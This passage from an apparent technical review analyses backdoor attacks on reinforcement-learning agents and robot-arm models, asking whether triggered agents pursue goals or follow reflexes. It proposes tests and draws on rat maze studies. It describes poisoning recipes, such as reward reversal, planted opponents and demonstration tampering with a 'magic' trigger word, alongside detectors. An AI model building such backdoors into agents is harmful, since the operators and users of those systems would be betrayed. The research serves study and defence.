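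The humanoid results are harder to judge because the highest baseline figure, 75.9%, is a maximum over several games. The 83.0% in You Shall Not Pass is above it. The 20.8% in Run to Goal and 34.4% in Sumo are far below it, but the baselines for those two games could be much lower.

Even an agent that does worse than both baselines may not be trying to lose. The CartPole agent described earlier pushed in one direction at every step and dropped its pole far sooner than random pushing would have. A fair test therefore also needs the most damaging fixed action or sequence of actions as a baseline. An ant that always moves to one side and then stops might reliably lose to an opponent that always runs straight at it. Testing the ant against opponents that approach from other angles would show whether it makes way for them too.

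Ashcraft and Karra's experiment with the Atari game Boxing avoids the complications of copying because they trained one network directly by reinforcement learning. They negated the game's reward whenever the trigger was present. The agent normally gains points for landing punches and loses them for taking punches, so in triggered games it earned more reward by getting hit.

One version of the agent reads the game's memory, and its trigger multiplies each value by ten and takes the remainder after division by 255. The other takes the screen image as input, and its trigger is a grey patch in the top left corner. Each agent trained on eight normal games and two triggered ones in parallel, the memory-reading agent for 21 million frames and the screen-reading agent for 25 million. Both averaged 52 points in normal games. With the trigger, the memory-reading agent averaged -66 and the screen-reading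 agent -60.

Random play in Boxing usually ends about even, so these agents seem to do much worse than random. Ashcraft and Karra give no score for an idle agent, which is probably harder to score below, because a boxer that stands still lands no punches and does little to avoid the opponent's. If an idle agent also averaged around -60, we could conclude from the triggered scores only that the agent had stopped fighting.

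The agent also faces only the game's built-in opponent. An agent could lose heavily to it by walking up and never throwing a punch. An opponent that backed away would be more informative, because an agent whose goal was to be hit would have to follow it around the ring.

### The worst action in each state

The attack in *BAFFLE* also starts from a policy trained to fail, but uses it to choose bad actions for individual states in a fixed dataset. The attackers train a policy on the data to minimize its return, then find the action it would take in each state they want to poison. They add the trigger to that state and store the bad action with a reward higher than 75% of the rewards in the clean data. In the main experiments, they replace 10% of the dataset with these poisoned entries.

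A fixed dataset helps attackers find damaging actions in more situations. A robot learning online to minimize its return might fall down immediately in every episode and never reach later states. The dataset comes from other policies, so it includes robots in full stride and cars mid-journey, and attackers can find a damaging action for each of these states. The best choice varies. For the running robot Half-Cheetah, the most damaging behavior would be to run backward as fast as possible, and for a car it would be to leave the lane.

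The victim's training doesn't reward it for low returns. The agent might look to an observer as if it is trying to fail, but it has learned from false records to expect success.

The policies that the attackers trained to fail were not always much worse than incompetent ones.

| Task | Best normal agent | Agent trained to minimize return |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559 | 252 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4706 | -374 |
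| Walker2D | 3596 | 137 |
| Carla-Lane | 440 | -143 |

On Half-Cheetah, the agent trained to minimize return scored -374. That is only slightly worse than the -300 scored, even without the trigger, by an agent that one of the nine standard algorithms had trained to maximize return but that failed to learn the task. A Half-Cheetah that ran backward at close to its forward speed should score thousands of points below zero.

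The effect of the trigger's timing is also evidence against a lasting aim. In the three robot tasks, showing the trigger for 20 steps in a row reduced performance by 53.9% to 64.7% on average. Spreading 20 single-step triggers over the whole episode reduced it by only 12.9% to 28.3%. If seeing the trigger once had switched on a lasting aim to fail, spreading the triggers out should have done at least as much damage, because the first would come early in the episode. The agents seem to have returned to normal between triggers. Several bad actions in a row are more dangerous because they can tip a robot over before it can recover.

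*BAFFLE* includes a control for whether the trigger itself confuses agents. Clean agents that saw the trigger were only slightly affected, so most of the damage comes from the backdoor.

### Reversing the reward for one teammate

In a cooperative game, reversing one agent's reward gives the team a traitor. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this to one of eight marines in StarCraft, in an earlier version of the BLAST attack. For 20 steps after the trigger, part of the traitor's reward is

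$$r^e = R_{max} + R_{min} - R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the team's normal reward and $R_{max}$ and $R_{min}$ are its limits. The best result for the team becomes the worst for the traitor, but the range stays the same. The other part is the same bonus as in BLAST for changing what teammates do next.

The table shows how much each mixture reduced the team's win rate compared with a clean team. VDN and QMIX are algorithms for training teams.

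| Weight on changing teammates' actions | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reversed reward only) | 79.1% | 69.0% |
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 0.8 | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| 1 (no reversed reward) | 13.2% | 11.2% |

The attack relies mostly on the reversed reward, which is high whenever the team scores little, even if the team isn't losing. The team earns points for damaging enemies, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for a win, and gets 0 when all its own units die. With limits of 0 and 200, the traitor earns the full 200 on any step when the team does no damage, whether its teammates are dying or standing safely out of range. It therefore has no direct incentive to get them killed, and a long standoff would give it more total reward than a quick defeat, as long as the reversed reward lasted.

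The traitor's behavior fits this incentive. In a recorded battle, it left the fight and drew some teammates out of position, much as the BLAST traitor did. The team's defeat could therefore be a side effect of the traitor learning to stop the shooting.

In BLAST, Fang and colleagues replaced the reversed reward with the failure-state term described earlier. With eight marines, the attack then cut VDN's winning rate by 96.7% instead of 91.6%, and QMIX's by 95.1% instead of 90.7%.

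The trigger cut the average reward of VDN teams by 48.6% with eight units, 49.4% with five and 86.1% with three. The team of three never won a triggered game under VDN or QMIX. A smaller team also suffers more when one member merely stops fighting, so these results need a baseline too. Replacing the traitor with an idle or random unit for the same 20 or 40 steps would show how much of the damage comes from sabotage and how much from the loss of a working teammate.

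### What a falling return can reveal

Most of these attacks lower the agent's score, so defenders can search for whatever lowers it. The detector in *PolicyCleanse* trains an opponent to do this search. The opponent first acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant, then stands still for 50 steps while the detector adds up the suspect agent's rewards. The opponent gets a bonus if an ant's total is abnormally low or if a humanoid falls. The cutoff for an abnormally low total depends on how the same agent scores against an idle opponent.

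In tests on 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each game, the detector classified every agent correctly after repeated searches from different random starting conditions. It could also find backdoors that trigger random actions or standing still, though less often, because those agents failed less. This makes it useful for finding harmful triggers, but an alarm doesn't show whether the agent was trying to lose.

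*Plan2Cleanse* searches for harmful sequences of opponent actions with a planning algorithm instead of training an opponent. In Run to Goal, it found a trigger from 99.7% of starting conditions for humanoids and 94.6% for ants, compared with 60.9% and 59.5% for *PolicyCleanse*. Random actions worked in 3.0% of cases for humanoids but 58.6% for ants. An ant's backdoor seems to respond to many kinds of odd behavior, so a successful search may not recover the attacker's chosen trigger.

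Both methods could miss a triggered goal that hardly affects the return. For example, a trojaned car might drive past a particular building on the way to the correct address. *Plan2Cleanse* lets defenders search for something other than a drop in return, such as a robot falling, so they could search for visits to that building if they already suspected it was the goal.

*PolicyGuard* looks for unusual behavior instead. Guo and Huang fit a statistical model to the agent's normal play and use the model's uncertainty to flag individual steps. The uncertainty rises when a combination of state and action is unlike those in the normal play. A randomly chosen triggered step has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen normal step about 86% of the time, for both TrojDRL and BackdooRL.

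This method doesn't need the score to fall, so it might detect some harmless detours. It could have more trouble with an agent that uses ordinary skills to pursue a triggered goal, because a car heading to the wrong address may make each turn normally. The BackdooRL results may reflect this problem, since detection was weakest for the ants, at 77%, compared with 88% to 90% for the humanoids. Perhaps an ant that makes way for its opponent looks more normal than a humanoid that throws itself to the ground.

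Guo and Huang define every backdoored agent as one that follows a policy $\pi_{fail}$ when triggered and $\pi_{win}$ otherwise. They apply this definition to BackdooRL, where the attackers trained a policy to lose, and to TrojDRL, where the attackers rewarded a single action. The definition is convenient for a detector that only has to raise an alarm, but it would also cover the MountainCar agent that keeps accelerating toward the goal and never reaches it.

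## How an attacker can reach a goal through a policy that has none

A trojaned policy can end up exactly where its attacker wants without having a goal of its own. The attacker may steer it from outside, the way a person steers a radio-controlled toy car around chair legs to the kitchen. The car's circuits only turn the wheels when a signal arrives, while the person holding the controller has the destination in mind. The attacker may instead have trained the policy to repeat one long routine.

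### Steering with repeated triggers

Ma and colleagues use this possibility to argue for single-action backdoors. They say an attacker can send a car to a new destination with just a new plan for firing the triggers repeatedly, whereas a policy-level backdoor would require retraining the car.

Suppose the corridor agent has two backdoors: a red light makes it step left and a blue light makes it step right. An attacker who can see the corridor can send the agent to any cell. If the lava and the exit trade places, the attacker switches from red to blue and the agent still dies in the lava. The agent and the attacker together pass the swap test, even though the policy contains only two reflexes.

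The triggers don't have to be very reliable either. Suppose the red light works 67.7% of the time, UNIDOOR's average for agents with several backdoors, and otherwise the agent takes its normal step toward the exit. Starting from cell 3, the chance of three successes in a row is only 31%. But the attacker can keep firing after a failure, so the chance that the agent reaches the lava before the exit is

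$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.323/0.677)^3} \approx 0.90.$$

The redirection argument is plausible, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it. In their experiments, they held a trigger on to make an agent fail, which requires no steering. In Acrobot, for example, the agent has to swing the end of a hanging chain above a certain height. It normally took 114 steps, but it never succeeded within the 500-step limit while the trigger for minimal torque was held on.

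CartPole would be a natural place to try steering, because its only actions are pushing left and pushing right, and agents with several backdoors took the correct target action 98.2% of the time. An attacker could try to bring the cart to a chosen spot while keeping the pole up. Steering looks much less practical in the multi-agent games, where the success rate for multiple backdoors was as low as 4.9%.

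It therefore matters how much the attacker does during the episode. Yang and colleagues' grid agent saw its trigger for one step and then got past the holes without further help, so its policy must have supplied the detours. When the attacker presents a trigger at every step, the detours may come from the attacker's choice of triggers.

### A network that decides when to fire

An attacker can also automate the choice. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, planted a backdoor through an opponent that the victim downloads to train against. This opponent can't alter the victim's observations or rewards, and influences the training only by how it plays:

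1. It normally plays to win, but occasionally stands still for four steps. This is the trigger.
2. A detector infers the victim's next actions from changes on the screen.
3. If the victim responds with the target actions, typically standing still for four steps, the opponent starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the victim's fist.
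4. Once the victim has gained enough, the opponent goes back to playing to win.

The attackers want the victim to learn a short script and nothing more. If the script starts at step $i$ and lasts $g$ steps, then

$$a_t = \begin{cases} b_{t-i+1} & \text{if } i \le t < i+g \\ \text{the normal policy's choice} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_g$ are the scripted actions. A victim that follows this rule freezes for four steps and then tries to win again.

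The goal of making the victim lose is trained into a separate *trigger network*, which any later opponent can use. The network takes the opponent's observations and outputs a number, and the opponent starts the trigger if the number is above 0. Liu and colleagues trained the network for 100,000 steps on the opponent's reward, minus a penalty for each trigger. This training rewards the network for freezing the victim when freezing does the most damage.

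The table shows results for victims trained with PPO against an opponent that had a 3% probability of starting a trigger. The success rates are for triggers fired at random times. The last two columns give the victim's return when the opponent spends 10% or 30% of its steps on triggers.

| Game and victim's network | Trigger success rate | Return, no triggers | Return, 10% | Return, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
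| Pong, CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The Boxing agent with an LSTM lost 84% of its return, although it would have been frozen for only about 27% of the steps if the triggers worked at the measured rate. A spectator might think it was trying to lose. The trigger itself probably doesn't confuse the agent, since a clean Pong agent scored 18.9 without triggers and 19.4 when they took up 30% of the opponent's steps. But freezing may do harm at almost any moment in Boxing, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from good timing without a comparison run that fires the same number of triggers at random.

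In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network to choose the trigger moments while the victim was still learning, and rewarded it when the victim complied. The victim's success rate generally exceeded 80% during training, but was only 12.4% to 26.2% in later tests on Pong. Their explanation is that the network had found moments when the victim could carry out the target actions without hurting its own performance. A success rate measured at moments the attacker picked may therefore reflect the attacker's skill more than what the policy learned.

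### Designing the policy and the disturbance together

*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) removes the trigger from the policy's input. The policy maps the current state to action probabilities, and the attacker interferes with what happens after the action, for example by slightly desynchronizing a motor. The attacker designs the policy and the disturbances together, then releases the policy for others to use.

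In simplified notation, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\pi_0,\,\pi_1} V_1(\pi_0, \pi_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_0(\pi_0) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,V_0^*.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the released policy, and $\pi_1$ is the rule for choosing disturbances from the attacker's recent, incomplete observations. $V_1$ is the attacker's return during the attack, $V_0$ is the policy's return on its official task without interference, and $V_0^*$ is the best possible return on that task. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the policy must earn at least 80% of the best return, so a victim who tests it will find it reasonably good.

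The attacker can choose among many policies that satisfy the constraint. Suppose a robot earns 20 for reaching a flag and loses 10 for falling into a trap. One route is safe, and the other passes a cell where the robot slips into the trap 10% of the time. Ignoring discounting, the safe route is worth 20 and the other is worth $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 10 = 17$, so both meet the 80% standard. If the attacker can raise the chance of slipping to 30%, the second route is worth only 11. An attacker who wants the robot to fail would release the policy that takes the second route, even though the robot heads for the flag whether or not the attacker interferes.

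Wei and colleagues tested the method on a six-by-six grid. A red flag is worth 20 to the robot, a yellow flag 2 and a trap -10. The robot normally has a 10% chance of slipping to each side, which the attacker can change to 0% or 30%. Wei and colleagues treat these changes as small disturbances, limited to 0.2, but the 30% setting reduces the chance of moving in the intended direction from 80% to 40%.

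When the attacker's rewards were the exact opposite of the robot's, the attack reduced the robot's return from 13.49 to 1.27 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Much of this drop would have happened without a specially chosen policy, since the return under attack was only 7.67 even at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the attacker has to release an optimal policy.

Another experiment gave the attacker its own rewards: 20 for the yellow flag, 10 for a trap and -2 for the red flag. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the robot's return under attack was -1.40 and the attacker's was 4.73.

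These two numbers put a limit on how well the attack worked. If we add the two sets of rewards, the traps cancel out, the red flag is worth 18 and the yellow flag 22. The returns add up to 3.33, so

$$18\,p_{\text{red}} + 22\,p_{\text{yellow}} = 3.33,$$

where each $p$ is the chance of reaching that flag, with late arrivals counted for less. It follows that $p_{\text{yellow}}$ is at most about 0.15 and $p_{\text{red}}$ at most about 0.19. The attack was evidently better at keeping the robot away from the red flag than at bringing it to the yellow one.

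This policy doesn't even have a triggered reflex by the grades in the first section. The attack changes which states the policy reaches, but not its action probabilities in any given state. The attacker's preferences influenced which policy the victim received, but the policy doesn't need to represent those preferences to act in line with them.

### Repeating a long sequence

A policy can also produce a long triggered episode without outside help by repeating a sequence it has learned. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes BackdoorVLA, an attack that trains robot arms to do this. The arms run on *vision-language-action models*, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a movement. These models learn by imitating demonstrations, so the attack involves no reward and is not reinforcement learning.

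The attackers alter 4% of the demonstrations. They put a popcorn container in the scene, add the word "magic" to the instruction, and replace the demonstrated movements with a sequence they choose. The table shows how often the trigger produced that sequence in four sets of simulated tasks.

| Task set | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 87.8% | 56.7% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.0% | 53.3% | 82.2% |
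| LIBERO-Goal | 92.2% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.2% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Average | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The overall average is 58.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the low rates on LIBERO-10 to its varied tasks and limited demonstrations. On a real arm, the attack succeeded in 50% of trials. For these trials, they trained a separate model for each of two target sequences: putting a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish can and putting it on a plate.

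Li and colleagues describe their success criterion as exact reproduction of the attacker's sequence, although a person who saw the arm pick up the chicken, carry it across the table and release it over the can would naturally describe this as a goal. If the criterion is taken literally, an arm that reached the same result by another route would fail, so a high score can't show that the arm would find another route. In their main experiments, they vary the trigger's shape, the amount of poisoned data and the length of training, but they don't move the objects the arm has to handle.

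*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that success from LIBERO's usual starting states is weak evidence of what a policy will do once the scene changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the target named in the instruction and found that even the untampered models it tested kept carrying out the original task. It attributes this to fixed associations between what the camera shows and how the arm moves.

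Such associations could be enough for BackdoorVLA. In Li and colleagues' formulation, the model chooses each movement from the current image and instruction, with no memory of earlier steps. It doesn't need to keep count of its steps, because the arm's position in the image shows how far through the sequence it is.

In a follow-up, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested BackdoorVLA with only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The arm was supposed to pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate. Averaged over the four task sets, it completed this sequence in only 10.6% to 17.9% of cases, depending on the model.

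The arms nearly always approached the object and failed later. On LIBERO-Spatial, the model OpenVLA-OFT released the object without leaving it stable on the plate in 45% of triggered episodes, yet it completed 91.6% of its ordinary tasks. We might expect a smaller gap if the trigger had given the model a new goal to pursue with its ordinary skills. A half-learned routine would explain the gap more easily, although the model had also seen very few demonstrations with that object.

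Huang and colleagues raised the average success rate to 78.2% with an attack that adjusts the trigger object's texture, position and size as well as the model. In one setting, replacing the original object with the adjusted one raised success from 20.4% to 86.4%, with the model trained the same way. They leave new arrangements of objects "unexplored", so even this stronger attack could be teaching the model a routine that works only in familiar scenes.

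### Persistence after the trigger disappears

Triggered behavior that continues after the trigger has gone may seem more like a goal than a reflex. But persistence only requires that something keeps a record of the trigger, and the record can be a place in a script. Suppose a light flashes once while the corridor agent is in cell 3, and the agent then walks left into the lava. Its memory $m$ could work in either of these ways:

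- In a script, $a_t = b_{m_t}$ and $m_{t+1} = m_t + 1$. The memory counts steps, and the agent takes the next action on the list whatever it observes.
- With a stored destination, $a_t = \pi'(o_t, m)$ and $m$ stays the same. The agent combines the destination with its current observation $o_t$ to choose each action.

Both agents take three steps left. *Plan2Cleanse* treats whether the trigger is active as part of the state, so a trojaned policy has one mode for normal states and another for triggered ones. This description fits both agents but doesn't specify what the triggered mode does.

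An attacker can also choose how long the effect lasts. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the trigger is a pattern across several observations and the effect continues for a "controllable duration". In tests on an agent that schedules cloud computing jobs, the attack had an average success rate of 97.5%. A set duration suggests that the effect ends after a fixed time rather than when the agent reaches a goal, because an agent heading for a goal would take longer if it started farther away.

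Short scripts don't need recurrent memory. The CNN victims in Liu and colleagues' experiments received the ten most recent frames at once, enough to cover a four-step trigger and a four-step response. The content of the script matters more. In Pong with an LSTM, the victim learned to repeat one action three times with a success rate of 62.0% to 67.3%, but the rate for "stay, up, down" was only 22.2%. To repeat an action, the network only has to track whether the script is still running, but in a mixed sequence it has to track which step comes next.

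Sometimes the behavior persists only because the trigger stays present. The word that BackdoorVLA adds to the instruction remains there for the whole episode. Zhan and colleagues trained household agents that "persistently" carry out an errand with a knife, but the knife is the trigger and presumably stays in view while the agent carries it.

### Checks that separate the policy from its help

Each arrangement calls for a check that takes away or holds constant whatever might be standing in for a goal.

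| Possible source of the apparent goal | Check | Result if the policy has the goal | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker steering with repeated triggers | Record the triggers from a successful episode and replay them unchanged in a new layout | The agent adapts its route | The agent repeats its moves and misses |
| A network choosing the moments | Fire the same number of triggers at random times | The damage stays about the same | The damage shrinks |
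| Disturbances matched to the policy | Compare action probabilities in the same states with the attack on and off | They differ | They match |
| A memorized sequence | Introduce the trigger partway through another task | The agent deals with the interrupted task and starts the errand | The agent makes movements that don't fit the situation |
| A timer or a place in a script | Flash the trigger briefly at different distances from the suspected destination | The behavior lasts until the agent arrives | The behavior lasts a fixed number of steps |

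Removing the trigger midway is a simpler check, but only one of the two outcomes is conclusive. If the agent keeps adapting its route toward the attacker's destination, the policy must be retaining some information after the trigger is gone. If the agent returns to normal, the attacker may have been steering it, or it may have been pursuing a target that it can't store in memory, which may be true of the agent in Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid.

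Wei and colleagues' policy will always pass the comparison of action probabilities, because the attack never enters the policy's input. If the probabilities match, the victim should then run an ordinary policy under the same disturbances to see how much of the damage any policy would suffer.

Introducing the trigger midway through a task would test BackdoorVLA in a situation that its poisoned demonstrations apparently didn't include. For example, the arm might already be holding a bowl when the popcorn container appears. If the policy then fails, it may have learned only a routine, or it may be unable to handle any interruption. Changing the ordinary instruction at the same moment, without the trigger, would show whether the policy can switch tasks at all.

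## Tests that move the target, the obstacles or the agent

Psychologists had much the same problem with rats in the 1940s. A rat that always starts from the same end of a maze and finds food in the same place may have learned where the food is, or it may only have learned to turn right at the junction. Clark Hull and his followers held that animals learn links between stimuli and responses, so the sight of the junction triggers the turn. Edward Tolman held that rats learn the layout of a maze and use it to choose their turns.

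*Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946) compared the two kinds of learning in a plus-shaped maze. Each rat started from one end on some runs and from the opposite end on others. For one group, the food stayed in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the second group, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, reports that every rat in the first group made ten correct runs in a row, but only three of the eight rats in the second group did so within 72 trials.

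The rats evidently learned a place more easily than a turn, at least in that room. But only one rule worked for each group, whereas a trojaned agent that always finds its destination in the same corner could succeed with either. Later experimenters trained rats in a setup where both rules worked, then added a probe trial, which Goodman (2021) describes in *Place vs. Response Learning*. During training, the rat always starts from the north arm and turns right to find food in the west arm. The experimenters then start it from the south arm. If the rat learned a turn, it goes right again and ends up in the east arm, but if it learned a place, it turns left and goes west.

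Whyte recounts that in Packard and McGaugh's 1996 experiment, most rats went to the trained place after 28 training trials, but most repeated the trained turn after another 28. According to Goodman, rats are also more likely to go to the place in a room with many landmarks, and to repeat the turn in a bare room or under stress. By the late 1950s, psychologists had largely stopped asking whether rats naturally learn places or turns.

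These results in rats are a good reason to test a trojaned agent at several points during training, because the rule it follows could change while its success rate stays the same. Longer training won't necessarily shift a network from places to turns, as it did the rats.

### Places and directions

In 1949, Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews pointed out a flaw in the probe trial. The west arm lies to the west from both starting points, so a rat that heads west at the junction looks as if it had learned a place. They separated direction from place by moving the whole maze around the room between trials. According to Whyte, rats that had to rely on place alone made the most errors, and rats that could go in a constant direction made the fewest.

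In *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, Hamilton, Akers and colleagues found both rules in the same task. Their rats learned to swim to a hidden platform in a pool 1.5 meters wide. The experimenters then removed the platform and slid the pool 75 centimeters across the room. This put the platform's old position in the room on the opposite side of the pool from where a rat would end up if it swam in its usual direction.

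| Training trials before the pool moved | Rats that favored the old place in the room | Rats that favored the usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 24 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 36 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The preference for the place after 12 trials was weak. In a comparison group whose pool stayed where it was, all eight rats searched in the right place after 12 trials. The standard test, which does not move the pool, would not have revealed any change.

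It takes more than one change to a test to tell whether a rat is repeating a turn, heading in a fixed direction or going to a place. Sliding the maze sideways can separate the place from the other two, but a rat that repeats its turn and a rat that heads west will still enter the same arm. Starting the rat from the opposite side separates the turn from the other two, but not the place from the direction. Whyte's design includes each change alone and a condition that combines them, and the combined condition isolates the direction. A tester who wants to know why a triggered agent ends up in one corner likewise needs several changes, chosen so that no two explanations predict the same result for all of them.

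### What each change should do

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a walled grid. After the trigger, it takes eight steps left and stops on a purple square at the left edge. At least four rules would produce this:

- a fixed action, "press left";
- a direction rule, "go left, stepping around anything in the way";
- a memorized trajectory, "press left eight times, then wait";
- target-seeking, "go to the purple square".

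The table shows what each rule predicts when a tester changes one thing and keeps the trigger the same.

| Change | Fixed action | Direction rule | Memorized trajectory | Target-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purple square moves to the right edge | Goes to the left edge | Goes to the left edge | Goes to the left edge | Goes to the right edge |
| A single block stands in the way | Pushes against it | Steps around it | Pushes against it until the count runs out | Steps around it |
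| A deep dead end lies in the way | Gets stuck | Gets stuck | Gets stuck | Backs out and goes around |
| The agent starts two rows higher and three columns farther right | Reaches the left edge two rows too high | Reaches the left edge two rows too high | Stops three columns short, two rows too high | Reaches the square |
| Something pushes the agent two rows down on the way | Reaches the left edge two rows too low | Reaches the left edge two rows too low | Stops two rows too low | Corrects its course |
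| The left and right controls swap, and the agent practices its normal task with them | Presses the old button and goes right | Goes left if the rule is about movement, right if it is about buttons | Takes eight steps right | Reaches the square |
| The purple square disappears | No change | No change | No change | Searches, stops, returns to its normal task or goes to the old spot |
| A second purple square appears nearby on the right | Goes left | Goes left | Goes left | Usually goes to the nearer square |

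The predictions assume that the agent can see the purple square from where it is and still behaves competently after the change.

Blocking a route is also an old test. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. As Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains, rats that had only learned which movements led to food should have chosen a path close to the old one, while rats that knew where the food was should have chosen a path that pointed toward it. The most popular choice pointed toward the food, though only 36% of the rats took it. A light near the food box was on during both training and the test, and critics argued that the rats had simply run toward it.

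The same criticism applies to an agent that simply steers toward a visible target, as the car that drove to the red circle may have done. Such an agent counts as target-seeking and will pass most of the tests in the table, including the relocation test, but a deep dead end will trap it.

Pushing the agent can distinguish a script that counts steps from a chain in which each scene sets off the next movement. According to Leising and Blaisdell, the psychologist John Watson thought rats learn mazes in a way close to such a chain. If a tester pushes the agent back along its route, a counting agent stops short, while a chained agent picks up the route again and appears to have corrected its course. A push to a square that the agent has never visited after the trigger is therefore more informative.

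Swapping the controls tests whether the agent responds to the link between its actions and their effects, which is one of Balleine and Dezfouli's two criteria for goal-directed action. Nearly any trained network would fail this test without practice, though. A policy without memory can't detect that "left" now moves it right, so even a perfect target-seeker would walk away from the square. The table therefore includes practice with the swapped controls on the normal task, with the trigger absent. If the agent then sees the trigger and presses the old button, the trigger is probably linked to the button itself. Pressing the new button is weaker evidence of a goal, because practice may only have relabeled the network's outputs, in which case a "move left" reflex would also produce the new button press.

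Removing the target is an easy way to test whether it affects the agent's behavior at all. If the agent takes the same paths with and without the purple square, the square isn't guiding it. If the paths differ only in the last step or two, the agent may be reaching the square by some other rule and responding to it only on arrival.

Giving an agent a choice between two targets, each sharing one feature with the original, can show which feature it follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, so it was mostly following the color. A tester could similarly give a trojaned car that drives to a red circle a choice between a red square and a blue circle.

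In another of their mazes, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of them. An attacker who rewards a task with several stages could similarly produce an agent that pursues one of the stages for its own sake.

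### Moving the cheese

The relocation test has given its clearest results on agents without backdoors. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different mazes in which a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agents ignored it and went to the top right corner.

These agents had never seen the test mazes, so they couldn't have been repeating one action or one route. They had learned to navigate unfamiliar mazes, but to a position rather than to the cheese. As in CoinRun, varying the walls and obstacles widely didn't help, because the reward was always in the same place in training.

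Varying the target's position during training helps, but the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made a large difference. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and made the region larger from one training run to the next. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

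*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual levels may not be enough to stop an agent from learning to seek the corner. Suppose the best possible return in each level is 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner gets the full return in the other levels and loses at most 1 in each unusual one, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 1% and training stops once the agent is within 2% of the best average return, the corner-seeking agent meets that criterion.

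Their remedy is to judge the agent by its worst levels instead of its average. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the return it misses there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

In *minimax regret* training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the minimax optimum can't lose much by following the wrong goal in any of the levels available to the adversary.

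In these experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. The regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents at 1%, and some did so at lower rates. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish and the wrong goal was to seek the dish. There, ordinary training produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of levels had the cheese off the dish. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the agents' regret badly.

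If an attacker rewards the agent for reaching a certain object but always puts it in the same corner, the trigger will probably send the agent to that corner. To make the agent follow the object, the attacker would have to move it in a substantial fraction of the triggered episodes. Ashcraft and colleagues did this in their driving task by randomizing the red circle's position in every episode.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also present relocation results in a better way than a single success rate. They ran an agent on 122 versions of a maze with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different square each time. Coloring each square by the agent's return gives a map of where it can find the cheese. In these maps, agents trained with more advanced methods and on more varied levels could find the cheese in more of the maze. A similar map for a triggered agent would show whether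 it follows its target everywhere, only near the old position, or only where the old route happens to pass.

### Subtracting the accidents

An agent can also reach a moved target by accident, because the target lies on its way to somewhere else. To measure how often this happens in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Interpreting this rate requires a comparison, because an agent that usually seeks the coin and sometimes fails could produce the same result.

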